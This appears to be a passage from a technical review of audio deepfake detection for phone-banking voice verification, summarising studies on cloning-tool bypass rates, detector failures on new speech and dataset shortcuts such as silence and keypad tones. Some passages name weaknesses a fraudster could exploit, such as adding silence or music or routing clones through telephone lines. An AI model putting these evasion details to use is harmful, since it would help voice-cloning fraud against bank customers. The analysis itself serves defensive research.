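In-the-Wild has no enrolled customers, so it cannot show whether a fake would also have passed as the right person. Hong and colleagues tested both defences on clones of the same 50 Mandarin speakers. They gave three open-source tools 20 minutes of genuine speech from each speaker, and each tool produced 20 minutes of cloned speech per speaker. The table shows the bypass rate, the share of clones that the verifier accepted as the target speaker, at the strict threshold described earlier (0.01% false acceptance).

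| Tool | Method | Speech the tool needs | Training time | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 0.5–2 min | about 10 min | 56.2% |
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 1–5 min | about 2 h | 82.7% |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 10–30 min | about 2 h | 43.1% |

Hong and colleagues mention bypassing commercial verification systems in their abstract, but they tested only a verifier they had trained themselves. A bank's own product could do better or worse. They also do not report how often the verifier rejected genuine speakers at this strict threshold. Every tool had 20 minutes of speech to work with, so the bypass rates don't show what an attacker could do with a 30-second voicemail greeting.

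For the detector, XLS-R with AASIST, Hong and colleagues used 30 of the speakers for training, 10 for tuning and 10 for testing. It had the lowest EER of the five detectors they compared on the same tools and new speakers. They then changed the test conditions:

| Test speech | EER |
|---|---|
| Same three tools, new speakers | 0.83% |
| The same, compressed as MP3 or Ogg | 0.84–0.94% |
| English, ASVspoof 2021 telephone track | 3.48% |
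| English, ASVspoof 2021 deepfake track | 4.59% |
| Same three tools, with background noise | 16.24% |
| Eight unseen synthesis systems | 24.84% |

The signal-to-noise ratio was 10 dB, so the speech had ten times the power of the noise. Training on clips distorted with the tool RawBoost lowered the EER to 2.55% on noisy speech and 0.53% on clean speech. Noise was therefore a serious problem for a detector trained on clean speech, but a fairly easy one to fix, at least at the level tested. Hong and colleagues suggest that the compression results apply to phone banking, but they tested MP3 and Ogg, which are formats for music and media files, and did not test a telephone codec on their own clones.

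The detector performed worst on eight newer systems, including three generations of NaturalSpeech and two of PromptTTS, which takes a written description of the voice it should produce. Hong and colleagues inspected the errors by hand and found that many involved speech from diffusion models, which build sound by gradually removing noise and can imitate natural rhythm and breathing. The same detector did well on the 2021 deepfake track, although those algorithms were also new to it, so novelty alone does not explain the rise in error to 24.84%. The newer fakes may be harder for any detector, or they may differ more from the three tools used in training, and this test cannot show which explanation is right.

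The figure also rests on only 326 clips, 157 genuine and 169 fake, or about 21 fakes per system. At the equal-error threshold, the detector misclassified 39 of the genuine clips. With so few clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 18% to 32%. Most of the fake clips came from systems that outsiders could not run or could hear only in demonstrations, and developers tend to put their best samples on a demonstration page. Hong and colleagues do not say where the genuine clips came from, so differences in recording may have contributed. The result is good evidence of a large drop in accuracy, but 25% is not a reliable estimate of such detectors' error rate on new tools.

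They did not run the verifier and the detector together. Suppose a new tool imitated voices as well as Bert-VITS2 and was as unfamiliar to the detector as these eight systems. If the verifier and the detector made independent errors, about a fifth of the tool's clones would pass both checks (0.827 × 0.248), and the detector would turn away about a quarter of the real customers.

### Pairing each fake with several kinds of genuine speech

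Most tests add new fakes but vary the genuine speech less. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*. They paired fakes from each of 164 synthesisers with genuine speech from each of nine sources, including audiobooks, meetings and celebrity interviews, and computed a separate EER for each of the 1,476 pairs.

Evaluations usually pool all test speech and report one EER, which lets the largest subset determine the threshold. In an example from Kwok and colleagues, the EER threshold for two subsets is −3.78. Replacing one of them with a third subset moves it to 1.95. Pooling all three gives −3.67, so the third subset has almost no influence on the threshold, and poor performance on it can go unnoticed.

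For each kind of genuine speech, Kwok and colleagues report the average EER over all synthesisers and the EER for the worst one, since an attacker would presumably choose the tool that the detector handles worst. They tested three detectors, all based on XLS-R. These are the results for the best of them, Wav2Vec-SCL:

| Genuine speech | Average EER | Worst synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| VCTK (read sentences) | 1% | 31% |
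| Audiobooks, clean | 3% | 43% |
| Acted emotion | 4% | 57% |
| Meetings, headset microphone | 7% | 73% |
| In-the-Wild (public figures) | 8% | 65% |
| Audiobooks, noisy or accented | 10% | 69% |
| Interviews, FakeAVCeleb | 12% | 75% |
| Interviews, AV-Deepfake-1M | 12% | 72% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 14% | 90% |

The fakes are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the genuine speech. The detector is more likely to give a real person a score typical of a fake when they speak in a noisy room or far from the microphone. A bank using the detector would either refuse more of these customers or have to lower its threshold and let more fakes in.

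The detectors had trained on speech from VCTK, so the 1% for that corpus is close to an in-domain result, and reporting only this row would make the detector look nearly perfect. The worst-case column also needs care because each pair combines recordings from unrelated sources, such as clean synthetic speech and a meeting recorded across a room. An attacker who calls a bank goes through a telephone line like everyone else, which would remove some of the differences that mislead the detector. Playing clean audio directly into the line would keep more of them.

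#### Errors by year and setting

The averages in the table are weighted towards older synthesisers, because 123 of the 164 come from the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof rounds. Berisha and colleagues regrouped the results for Wav2Vec-SCL by the release year of the fakes and the setting of the genuine speech. Errors were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021 and modest for 2022, then rose sharply for 2024 in nearly every setting. They rose most for meetings, interviews and social media clips and least for read speech. The results for 2024 also varied more between synthesisers.

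Detectors appear to do steadily worse against newer tools, and Berisha and colleagues attribute this to newer synthesisers erasing the traces that detectors rely on. They also argue that no training set can cover every combination of tool, device, language and speaking style. But the years in this comparison are when the datasets appeared, and some of the fakes are older. The 2021 deepfake data, for example, include fakes from a 2018 voice conversion contest. The datasets also differ in much besides age. The 2022 results rest on five synthesisers from one dataset of emotional speech, and the 2024 results on 35 from four datasets. The rise in errors in 2024 is large and broad enough to take seriously, but it is a less reliable measure of how fast detectors become outdated.

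All three detectors were also trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data, with vocoder fakes added for Wav2Vec-SCL. The results, like those from In-the-Wild in 2022, therefore apply to detectors trained on a narrow range of data, and models trained on much larger collections might do better.

### Deepfakes that people reported in 2024

Researchers make the fakes in most test sets with tools they can run themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead used media that people had flagged as possibly fake, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could submit a link or file for checking. Its audio part has 56.5 hours of speech in 42 languages. People usually submitted what they could not judge themselves, so both the fakes and the genuine clips are harder to judge than average.

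Seven people labelled the material by tracing each item to its original source or to published fact-checks, and left out items that remained unclear. The team leader rechecked 342 audio items and disagreed with the first label on 7.9% of them, but only 0.6% of the items were labelled real by one and fake by the other.

Chandra and colleagues mainly report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine clip and a random fake in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. They tested three open-source audio detectors, first as published and then after further training on 60% of the new collection, keeping the rest for testing.

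| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 (self-supervised front end) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

As published, all three detectors performed close to chance, including the one with a self-supervised front end. Further training improved them a great deal, which suggests that the training data was more of a problem than the designs. But the test clips now came from the same collection as part of the training data, so the last column shows in-domain results, and performance could drop again on the next year's fakes.

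Commercial products did better without this training. Chandra and colleagues evaluated the December 2024 versions of audio models from companies including Pindrop, Reality Defender and Hiya, and published the results without naming the products. The best had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 89% of clips correctly. It caught 84% of the fakes, and 11% of the clips it flagged were genuine. These figures may be too high, because some of the labels depended partly on commercial detectors like those being tested. When labellers could not tell from a recording's source whether it was fake, they marked it as fake only if they heard signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

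The retrained detectors still made many errors on certain kinds of audio. Accuracy was 7 percentage points lower on languages other than English, 8 points lower with background noise and 18 points lower with music. The detectors missed far more fakes when there was music, which anyone can add. Part of the remaining error comes from the set-up, because Chandra and colleagues cut each recording into four-second pieces and some of them are silent. No detector can judge a voice from silence, and accuracy on the silent pieces was 35 points lower.

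### Training on as many artefacts as possible

If narrow training data cause much of the gap, the obvious remedy is broader data. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, took this further than most. They added a stage between the pretraining of a self-supervised model and its fine-tuning for a particular task, and called it post-training. The model sees labelled speech and learns to tell untouched recordings from speech with any artefact of processing. They used 56,000 hours of genuine speech and 18,000 hours of processed speech, in over 100 languages. The processed part has four kinds of material:

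- speech from synthesis and voice conversion tools, including the main ASVspoof collections
- genuine recordings rebuilt by vocoders
- old or poor recordings that software had restored
- recordings passed through neural codecs

A real person spoke the words in restored and codec speech, so it is not fake in the sense that matters to a bank. Ge and colleagues included it to teach the model to notice fine traces of processing. As a result, the model could reject genuine customers if their phones or networks begin to process speech with similar methods.

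The resulting models did well on several datasets not used in their training. The largest, with 2.2 billion parameters, had an EER of 1.23% on In-the-Wild and 4.67% on a Mandarin set from the ADD 2023 challenge. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, however, its EER was 27.77%, and the best of the models had 25.78%. The original P3 detector had an EER of 43% on that set, so post-training removed a large part of the error, but an EER of about 25% is still far too high for a detector that decides on its own. Ge and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning on part of Deepfake-Eval-2024, their models outperformed detectors without post-training, but fine-tuning again requires examples from the target source.

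The training data may help explain why In-the-Wild is now so much easier than Deepfake-Eval-2024. Ge and colleagues included over 1,000 hours of celebrity speech from VoxCeleb2, and In-the-Wild also consists of speech by celebrities and politicians. Around 90% of the hours of genuine speech come from one multilingual audiobook collection. The telephone track of ASVspoof 2021, with 16 hours of genuine speech, seems to be the only training material made specifically to represent phone calls.

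Distorting the training clips helped greatly against noise in the test by Hong and colleagues, but it was less dependable on speech from unseen sources. RawBoost almost always improved results on In-the-Wild and the ADD set, but it raised the smallest wav2vec 2.0 model's EER on another set, FakeOrReal, from 1.05% to 21.94%. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary noise, speed and volume changes during training made their Whisper models worse, even on clips with the same distortions. An operator who adds such training for noisy calls would need to check that it has not worsened detection in other conditions.

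#### Fakes built from codec tokens

Many recent synthesis systems generate a sequence of tokens, which a neural codec turns into sound, instead of using a traditional vocoder. They leave different traces from those in older training data. An easy way to prepare a detector is to pass genuine recordings through many codecs and label the results as fake. In *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on codec-based generators that were not in the training data. They used one test set with 17 generators and a new one of their own with 40.

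| Detector | EER, 17 generators | EER, 40 generators |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019 | 18.92% | 32.06% |
| The same, trained on speech rebuilt by codecs | 11.91% | 27.07% |
| Post-trained model, no further training | 3.95% | 22.19% |
| Post-trained model, trained on rebuilt speech with varied features | 3.00% | 21.80% |

The first detector's EER of 0.12% on the 2019 test was almost no guide to its performance on codec-based fakes. Post-training helped much more than codec-rebuilt speech alone. Chen and colleagues' own method, which randomly shifts feature statistics during training to imitate unfamiliar sources, brought only a small further gain. On the larger set, even the best model misjudged more than a fifth of the clips.

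It is unclear why the second set is so much harder, since Chen and colleagues collected both in the same way, mainly from the generators' demonstration pages. They suspect that longer clips, some over two minutes, and differences in language and recording are responsible, but they have not tested this. A developer who had tested only on the first set would have reported 3% and concluded that the problem was almost solved.

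The best detector can also depend on the generator. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, made 12,000 fakes with three recent systems and found that published detectors that caught speech from one system could fail on speech from another. They work for a vendor, UncovAI, and report near-perfect results for its product, so other groups need to repeat the comparison before anyone relies on those results.

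### How close these clips are to a bank's calls

Almost all of this speech comes from media and research recordings: celebrities, audiobooks, meetings, interviews and social media posts. None of it comes from customers phoning a bank. Callers speak spontaneously on whatever phone they have, so the harder rows in the table from Kwok and colleagues are probably a better guide to performance on calls than the read sentences of VCTK. But phone calls also differ from these recordings, so detectors could do better or worse on them than these tests suggest.

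Training on the right source helps a great deal. Lopez and colleagues more than halved their EER on the ASVspoof 5 test set by training only on that contest's data, with no other changes. But the gains from retraining in these studies came from labelled examples of both genuine and fake speech. Banks have a large supply of genuine speech from their own lines, which gives them an advantage over the researchers, and few confirmed fakes.

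The fakes also differ from those a fraudster would use. Their makers wanted to amuse, to mislead the public or to demonstrate a product, and did not need to get past a verifier. Some clips that detectors miss might therefore fail the voice match anyway, whereas a fraudster would discard such clips and try again. Only Hong and colleagues measured the voice match, and their speakers came from a speech-synthesis corpus, not from telephone calls.

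Nearly all of these results are EERs or AUCs, so they leave out the errors that come from setting a threshold in advance. In the cross-testing, each of the 1,476 pairs has its own equal-error threshold. An operator applying a single threshold to all of them would probably make more errors on average than the 8% that Kwok and colleagues report for their best detector.

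## Controlled experiments on why detectors fail on new speech

Detectors could be failing on unfamiliar speech because the new fakes are better made or because they differ from the fakes in the training data. Knowing the cause would help determine whether detectors need to be more capable or trained on different data. The tests in the previous section changed too many things at once to separate these explanations, but controlled experiments, which change one thing at a time, can help.

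### Harder or only different

Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, separate the two explanations by training a second copy of each detector on the new data. Write $E(A \to B)$ for the EER of a detector trained on dataset $A$ and tested on dataset $B$. The performance gap is the out-of-domain EER minus the in-domain EER, and it splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E(\text{old} \to \text{new}) - E(\text{old} \to \text{old})}_{\text{gap}} = \underbrace{E(\text{new} \to \text{new}) - E(\text{old} \to \text{old})}_{\text{hardness}} + \underbrace{E(\text{old} \to \text{new}) - E(\text{new} \to \text{new})}_{\text{difference}}$$

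Hardness is the extra error that remains on the new data even when the detector has trained on that data, and difference is the error that this training removes.

The equal error rate (EER) of a detector with a wav2vec 2.0 front end rose by 30.3 points when it moved from the ASVspoof 2019 data to In-the-Wild. Suppose, for illustration, that its EER on the 2019 data was 1%. Its EER on In-the-Wild would then be 31.3%, and a copy trained on In-the-Wild would have an EER of 1.1% there. The hardness part of the gap, which comes from In-the-Wild being harder, is 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 points. The difference part, which comes from training on data unlike the test data, is 31.3 − 1.1 = 30.2 points, almost the whole gap.

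The table gives the same split into hardness and difference, in EER points, for all four detectors. LCNN is a small convolutional network, and Whisper is the speech recognition model from the previous section. All four detectors were trained on the 2019 data.

| Detector | 2019 clips cut to 0.25 s | 2021 telephone track | 2021 deepfake track | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 13.4 + 4.2 | 7.2 + 13.4 | 1.7 + 25.0 | −1.5 + 79.7 |
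| RawNet2 | 30.4 + 3.0 | −0.6 + 15.9 | −2.2 + 20.3 | −6.4 + 47.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 11.8 + 11.2 | 0.6 + 11.2 | 0.1 + 14.0 | 0.1 + 30.2 |
| Whisper | 8.4 + 16.6 | 0.8 + 9.9 | 0.1 + 15.1 | −0.5 + 31.9 |

A negative hardness means that the new dataset is easier than the old one for a detector trained on it. LCNN's total gap on In-the-Wild is 78.2 points. Since an EER can't be below zero, its EER there must have averaged at least 79.7%. Like ResNet18 in the previous section, it did much worse than guessing, so whatever marked genuine speech in the 2019 data was probably more common among the fakes in In-the-Wild.

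The first column is a check that the method can detect hardness at all. Müller and colleagues cut every test clip to a random quarter of a second, which gives any detector less information. For LCNN and RawNet2, most of the performance loss came from hardness, as expected. For wav2vec 2.0, hardness and difference contributed about equally, and for Whisper, difference contributed more. Those two models need longer inputs, so the researchers repeated the snippet until it was long enough, and looped speech is probably unlike anything in the training data.

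Low hardness shows that a detector can do well on a source after training on labelled examples from it, but not that every new cloning tool leaves traces a detector could find. Müller and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the other 20%. In-the-Wild covers only 58 people, so the training and test clips probably share speakers, cloning tools and even source recordings. A detector can do well on such a test by learning incidental features of those files.

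The fakes also date from 2022 or earlier. Chandra and colleagues' figures for deepfakes from 2024 allow a rough version of the same calculation. AASIST's AUC fell by 0.57 between the 2019 data and the new clips, and further training on some of the new clips recovered 0.48 of that. The remaining 0.09 suggests that the 2024 fakes were somewhat harder to detect, as well as different from the 2019 data.

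Müller and colleagues conclude that larger detectors will not close the performance gap. They found smaller gaps for the two pretrained models, so pretraining data seems to matter. Their method measures how much of the error comes from the training data, but it does not identify what the detector learned from that data.

### Silence at the start of a clip

For the 2019 data, the silence around the speech is part of the reason detectors fail on new speech. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found that the genuine clips begin and end with much longer silences than most of the fakes. Developers usually trim silence from a speech synthesiser's training recordings, so its output starts almost at once.

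A small network was trained on only the length of the silence at the start of each clip, to measure how much that length reveals about whether the clip is spoofed. It had an EER of 15.1% on the 2019 evaluation set, and 17.4% and 19.9% on the progress subsets of the 2021 deepfake and telephone tracks.

Müller and colleagues then trained four ordinary detectors on the 2019 data, with and without the silences. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes the clip frame by frame.

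| Detector | EER, silence kept | EER, silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| RawNet2 | 3.6% | 15.5% |

Without the silences, none of the four detectors beat the network that received only the silence length. When the researchers trained an LSTM on the original clips and trimmed the silences only from the test clips, its EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3% because it had learned to rely on them.

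Trimming did much less harm on the development set, where the CNN's EER rose only from 0.15% to 0.68%. The fakes in that set come from the same six algorithms as those in the training set. The CNN could still recognise these algorithms from the speech itself, but it needed the silence to catch unfamiliar ones. Most of the new algorithms also produced short silences, so the CNN's reliance on silence looked like an ability to generalise.

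Silence can be a legitimate cue, because a quiet passage in a real recording contains faint background and microphone noise that a synthesiser may imitate badly. Trimming the silence removes this evidence as well as the length cue, so the increases in the table probably overstate the effect of length alone. But the length of a silence is not evidence of who or what produced the speech, and a fraudster can add half a second of silence with any audio editor.

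### Clicks and keypad tones in the 2017 data

Researchers had already found similar problems in the 2017 ASVspoof data, which consist of genuine recordings and replays of them. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, note that more than 60 papers had used this dataset without asking why the detectors worked. They inspected the training and development recordings and found several patterns that had nothing to do with replay:

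| In the training set | Genuine | Replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Click at the start | 36% | 2% |
| Keypad tone at the start | 0% | 46% |
| More than 10 ms of pure digital silence at the start | 19% | 0% |

The organisers made the replays by joining genuine utterances into long recordings with a keypad tone between them, playing these back, and cutting the result apart at the tones. Some cuts left part of a tone in the replayed speech.

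Chettri and colleagues tested whether detectors used each pattern by editing test clips and scoring them again with the same detector and threshold. One of their detectors copied the design of the best system in the 2017 contest. When they removed everything before and after the speech, this detector rejected 658 of 1,298 genuine clips, up from 139. They then copied a tenth of a second from the start of one genuine recording, including its click, and attached it to the replays the detector had caught. The detector accepted 6,195 of 12,008 replays, up from 1,286.

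Removing the keypad tones, by contrast, changed the detector's decision on only three of 136 replays it had caught. The tones were an almost ideal shortcut, present in nearly half the replays and in no genuine clip, yet the detector hardly used them. A pattern in the data shows only that a shortcut is available, so finding out whether a detector depends on it requires an edit like this one.

The contest-style detector's EER rose from 10.7% to 14.6% after retraining on speech without the surrounding sound. The increase is much smaller than in the 2019 experiments, so this detector had also learned something useful about replay. Chettri and colleagues consider 14.6% the more trustworthy figure.

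### Planting a cue on purpose

These studies started from flaws that somebody had noticed. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, created the flaws themselves, to see how readily detectors pick them up. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a change that has nothing to do with whether speech is fake, such as MP3 compression or added noise.
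2. Apply it to every training clip of one class, either all the genuine ones or all the fakes, and train a detector.
3. Test the detector on clips in which the same class carries the change, so that the cue still works.
4. Test it again with the change moved to the other class, so that the cue misleads.

The table shows results for a Gaussian mixture model, an older statistical method that had an EER of 7.9% on the unaltered 2019 data. Where there are two figures, one comes from planting the cue in the genuine clips and the other from planting it in the fakes.

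| Planted cue | EER, same class in the test | EER, other class in the test |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| MP3 compression | 0.0% | 97.9–100.0% |
| Pauses replaced by digital silence | 0.6–2.4% | 81.7–90.5% |
| µ-law coding | 0.4% | 78.8–82.0% |
| Loudness | 7.6–7.8% | 8.4–9.0% |

With noise as the cue, the detector went from no errors to getting nearly every clip wrong, although both tests used the same voices and synthesis algorithms. Loudness made little difference. The researchers set it at random within a range, so the altered clips may not have stood out much.

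Shim and colleagues also tested LCNN and AASIST, but their table lists identical error rates for these two detectors in every row, which is presumably a misprint. They separately fitted a regression to the detectors' scores, and its results do differ between the two. The regression estimates the average gap between the scores of genuine and fake clips as

$$d + 2\beta \;\text{ if the cue stays with its class,} \qquad d - 2\beta \;\text{ if it moves to the other class,}$$

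where $d$ measures how well the detector separates the classes and $\beta$ measures the pull of the planted cue. Both are in standard deviations of the score. For AASIST with white noise, $d$ is 0.50 and $\beta$ is 0.60, so the gap is 1.70 with the cue in place and −0.70 with the cue reversed. The average fake then scores higher than the average genuine clip. For loudness, $\beta$ is 0.008, and the gap barely moves.

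µ-law coding matters to anyone who verifies callers, because it is one of the standard ways of coding speech on telephone networks. Suppose a bank trained a detector on its own recorded calls as genuine speech and on clean files from cloning tools as fakes. It would plant a cue by accident, since all the genuine clips would carry the traces of the telephone line and none of the fakes would. A fraudster's clone would pick up the same traces on its way to the bank and could look genuine as a result. Sending the training fakes through the same lines first would remove this particular cue.

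Real datasets are rarely as lopsided as these constructed ones. In the 2017 data, only about a third of the genuine training clips had a click. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cues that only some of the clips carry, and to speaker verification. It also adds an observational version, which measures a suspect property such as the signal-to-noise ratio in existing recordings and estimates how strongly the scores depend on it. This version needs no new training, but it gives weaker evidence about causes because something else may vary along with the property.

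### The same tests on a current detector

Most of the detectors in these experiments had no pretrained front end. In July 2026, Rubio, Bello and colleagues tested one that did, XLS-R with a classifier from the same family as AASIST, in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They trained five versions. One kept the pretrained XLS-R frozen, and the other four fine-tuned it. Two of these four used only the 2019 data, and two added the ASVspoof 5 training data. In each pair, one version trained on clips distorted with RawBoost, which helped against noise in the previous section, and the other used a wider mix of distortions that also trimmed silence from some clips at random.

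The researchers then added four seconds of digital silence to the start of the fakes in the 2019 evaluation set. They measured a normalised detection cost, on which 1 means no better than a trivial system, at a threshold fixed on the unaltered clips. They report relative increases, from which the costs in the last column follow:

| Training data | Distortions in training | Cost, unaltered | Cost, silence added to fakes |
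|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RawBoost | 0.004 | about 0.26 |
| 2019 | Mix with trimming | 0.203 | about 0.30 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | RawBoost | 0.006 | about 0.10 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | Mix with trimming | 0.261 | about 0.20 |

The first detector's detection cost rose more than sixtyfold, so a modern pretrained front end does not prevent the silence shortcut. The cost was almost the same whether Rubio and colleagues added the silence to fakes alone or to genuine clips as well. Genuine clips with extra silence still passed, as expected if the detector treats silence as a sign of genuine speech.

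Part of the increase may instead come from missing speech. The detector works on about four seconds of audio, and Rubio and colleagues do not say whether they added the silence before or after cutting the clips to that length. If they added it before cutting, most of the speech would have fallen outside the detector's window. But silence at the end of the clip, which leaves the speech in place, also raised the first detector's cost to about 0.18, so missing speech can't explain the whole effect.

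Adding the ASVspoof 5 data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The ASVspoof 5 organisers trimmed the silence from the evaluation clips but not from the training clips, which have the same imbalance as the 2019 data. Rubio and colleagues conclude that adding data does not help if the new data have the same flaw.

The researchers also conclude that trimming in training frees the detector from the shortcut. The relative figures support this, but the version trained on trimmed 2019 data still performed worse than its RawBoost counterpart. Its cost was fifty times higher on unaltered clips, and still slightly higher after the researchers added silence to the fakes. On the 2021 telephone data, which was new to both, its cost was 0.44, compared with 0.30. Trimming may not explain all of the difference, because the training mix also contained several other distortions, including noise, echo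 and telephone coding.

### What an intervention can prove

Editing test clips gives good evidence about a finished detector. If silence is added to a fake, nothing else changes and the score rises, the silence caused the rise. Chettri and Rubio and their colleagues made edits of this kind. Planting a cue in the training data instead tests what a detector will learn when that cue is present. Experiments of this second kind by Shim and colleagues show that detectors learn to use noise and compression very easily, but not that any particular product has done so.

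An edit that tests for a shortcut must also leave the real traces of synthesis intact. When Rubio and colleagues removed all sound below 2 kHz from both real and spoofed clips, every detector they tested performed much worse. They attribute this to the loss of useful evidence, since most of the information in speech lies in that range. But they acknowledge that the drop could also come from removing a shortcut, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

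No intervention can show that a detector is free of shortcuts, because researchers can only test the cues they think of. After the 2017 contest, the organisers published a corrected version of the data to remove the digital silence that gave away genuine clips, but Chettri and colleagues found the clicks, the tones and some remaining silence in it. When Müller and colleagues measured hardness and difference in 2024, they first trimmed the silences from every dataset, but the wav2vec 2.0 detector still lost 30 points on In-the-Wild.

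One possible explanation for what remains is the voice itself, a cue that trimming would not remove. According to *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026), synthesis systems often give their output a characteristic "model voice", and a detector can learn to recognise that voice instead of signs of synthesis.

The detector may also have learned real traces of synthesis that are specific to one tool. Pascu, Oneață and colleagues (2024), in *Easy, Interpretable, Effective*, looked for such traces in the 16 training and development attacks of ASVspoof 5. They computed 88 simple properties of each clip, such as loudness and the length of its unvoiced stretches, and tried to detect each attack with a threshold on a single property. In one attack, the unvoiced stretches were on average half as long as in genuine speech, and their length alone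 gave an EER of 10.3%. The two best properties for each attack, each used on its own, gave an average EER of 15.7%. For a YourTTS attack, each of the two gave 0.8%.

These fingerprints transferred well between closely related tools, but the average EER between the training attacks and the development attacks was 52.9%, no better than guessing. Pascu and colleagues attribute this to differences in the design of the synthesisers. Design can't fully explain it, because the eight training attacks come from four different designs and the same properties worked fairly well across all of them, with an average EER of 20%. Something else the training attacks have in common, such as the recordings or processing their makers used, probably contributes.

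Pascu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on all the features of a wav2vec 2.0 model, using one attack at a time. Its EER was at most 0.5% on the attack it had trained on, but averaged between 4.7% and 25.3% on the other 15, depending on the training attack. Features from a large pretrained model therefore carry over to new tools much better than single acoustic properties do, but the classifier's performance can still depend heavily on which fakes it trained on. This dependence would appear as "difference" in the decomposition of Müller and colleagues even if the dataset contained no accidental cues. Cleaning up the silences and clicks would not remove it, and only training on fakes from a wider range of tools could.

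## Theoretical limits on detecting synthetic speech

Berisha and colleagues argue that more training data will never be enough to eliminate detectors' errors on new speech, even if narrow data cause most of them. They argue that the conditions a detector has to handle multiply faster than anyone can record them, and that some fakes may be so close to real speech that no detector could tell them apart. Neither claim depends on a particular model, so if they hold, a better detector would not overcome these limits.

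### Coverage debt

Berisha and colleagues list eight things that vary between recordings: the device, the room, the codec or transmission channel, processing by the platform (such as automatic volume control), speaking style, language, accent and the cloning tool. If a developer wants $n$ training clips for every combination, the total is

$$n \prod_{i=1}^{8} k_i$$

where $k_1$ is the number of devices, $k_2$ the number of rooms, and so on down the list. With only five settings each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. If telephone networks adopt one new codec, the developer has to cover another 5⁷ = 78,125, because the codec can occur with every device, room, language and so on. A sixth setting for all eight factors would raise the total to about 1.7 million.

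A hundred four-second clips for each of the original 390,625 combinations would total about 43,000 hours. Ge and colleagues used more than that for post-training, but most of their genuine speech came from audiobooks, which covered few of the combinations.

Berisha and colleagues use the term "coverage debt" for the gap between the conditions a detector will meet and those in its training data. Developers cannot easily record some combinations of conditions, because bank calls are private and some dialects have few speakers. Other combinations do not exist until somebody releases a new codec or tool. An attacker needs to find only one combination that the training does not cover. If a detector had adequate training for 95% of combinations, a fraudster who tried 20 at random would have a 64% chance of hitting at least one of the others.

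### How many combinations need their own data

The count of 390,625 rests on the assumption that training on one combination does not help a detector with any other. If each codec, room or accent instead had the same effect on the sound whatever the other settings were, the training clips would need to include each of the 40 settings, but not every combination. If settings interacted in pairs, for instance because a codec distorts one language more than another, the clips would need to cover 700 pairs, and each clip covers 28.

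Berisha and colleagues doubt that much of a spoofing detector's performance carries over to new conditions. They argue that speech recognition works in new conditions because words and sounds have a stable structure, whereas a spoofing detector relies on small leftover differences between real and synthetic audio that change from one condition to the next. The acoustic fingerprints that Pascu and colleagues found in ASVspoof 5 did change in this way, but features from a pretrained model carried over to new tools much better.

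Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, tested how far variety in the training data can replace volume. They trained detectors on controlled mixtures of up to eight collections of genuine speech and up to 16 synthesisers, then evaluated them on ten other datasets. A detector trained on an eighth of the data from each of eight collections consistently beat one trained on all the data from a single collection. Errors fell as a power law, so each doubling of the number of collections or synthesisers cut them by roughly the same proportion.

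Adding more synthesisers to the training data mainly improved accuracy at a fixed threshold, while adding more collections of genuine speech mainly lowered the EER and sometimes reduced accuracy at that threshold. A developer who judged training data by EER alone could therefore choose a mixture that performs worse in use.

Huang and colleagues then combined public datasets and capped the number of clips from each pairing of genuine source and synthesiser. With a cap of 100 clips, 40 hours of audio gave an average EER of 3.43% on ten test sets, or 4.0% without the two that resembled the training data. All 6,400 hours, unbalanced, gave 3.29%. Forty hours hold about 36,000 four-second clips, enough for less than a tenth of the 390,625 combinations even with one clip each, so the detector must have learned something that carried over to other combinations.

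Their final detector, trained on 12,000 hours of data, had an average EER of 1.65% on eight outside datasets. The largest post-trained model from Ge and colleagues averaged 3.94% on the same datasets, though it had more than twice as many parameters and was trained on 74,000 hours of data.

But none of the balanced mixtures brought the EER below 13% on CFAD, a Chinese dataset. In a separate test on nine commercial speech services, the final detector recognised 96% of the fakes on average, but only 86% of those from ElevenLabs and 87% of those from Qwen3. This test contained no genuine speech, so it did not measure how many real callers the detector would reject at the same threshold.

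Developers can also cover some factors without new recordings, by adding noise or codec effects to existing clips or by starting from a multilingual pretrained front end. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes "one-class" detectors, which learn mainly what genuine speech is like and treat anything else as suspect. Ideally, the cloning tool would no longer be a factor, leaving 78,125 combinations. In practice, these detectors still need some fakes for tuning, and they could reject a genuine caller whose line or accent is unfamiliar.

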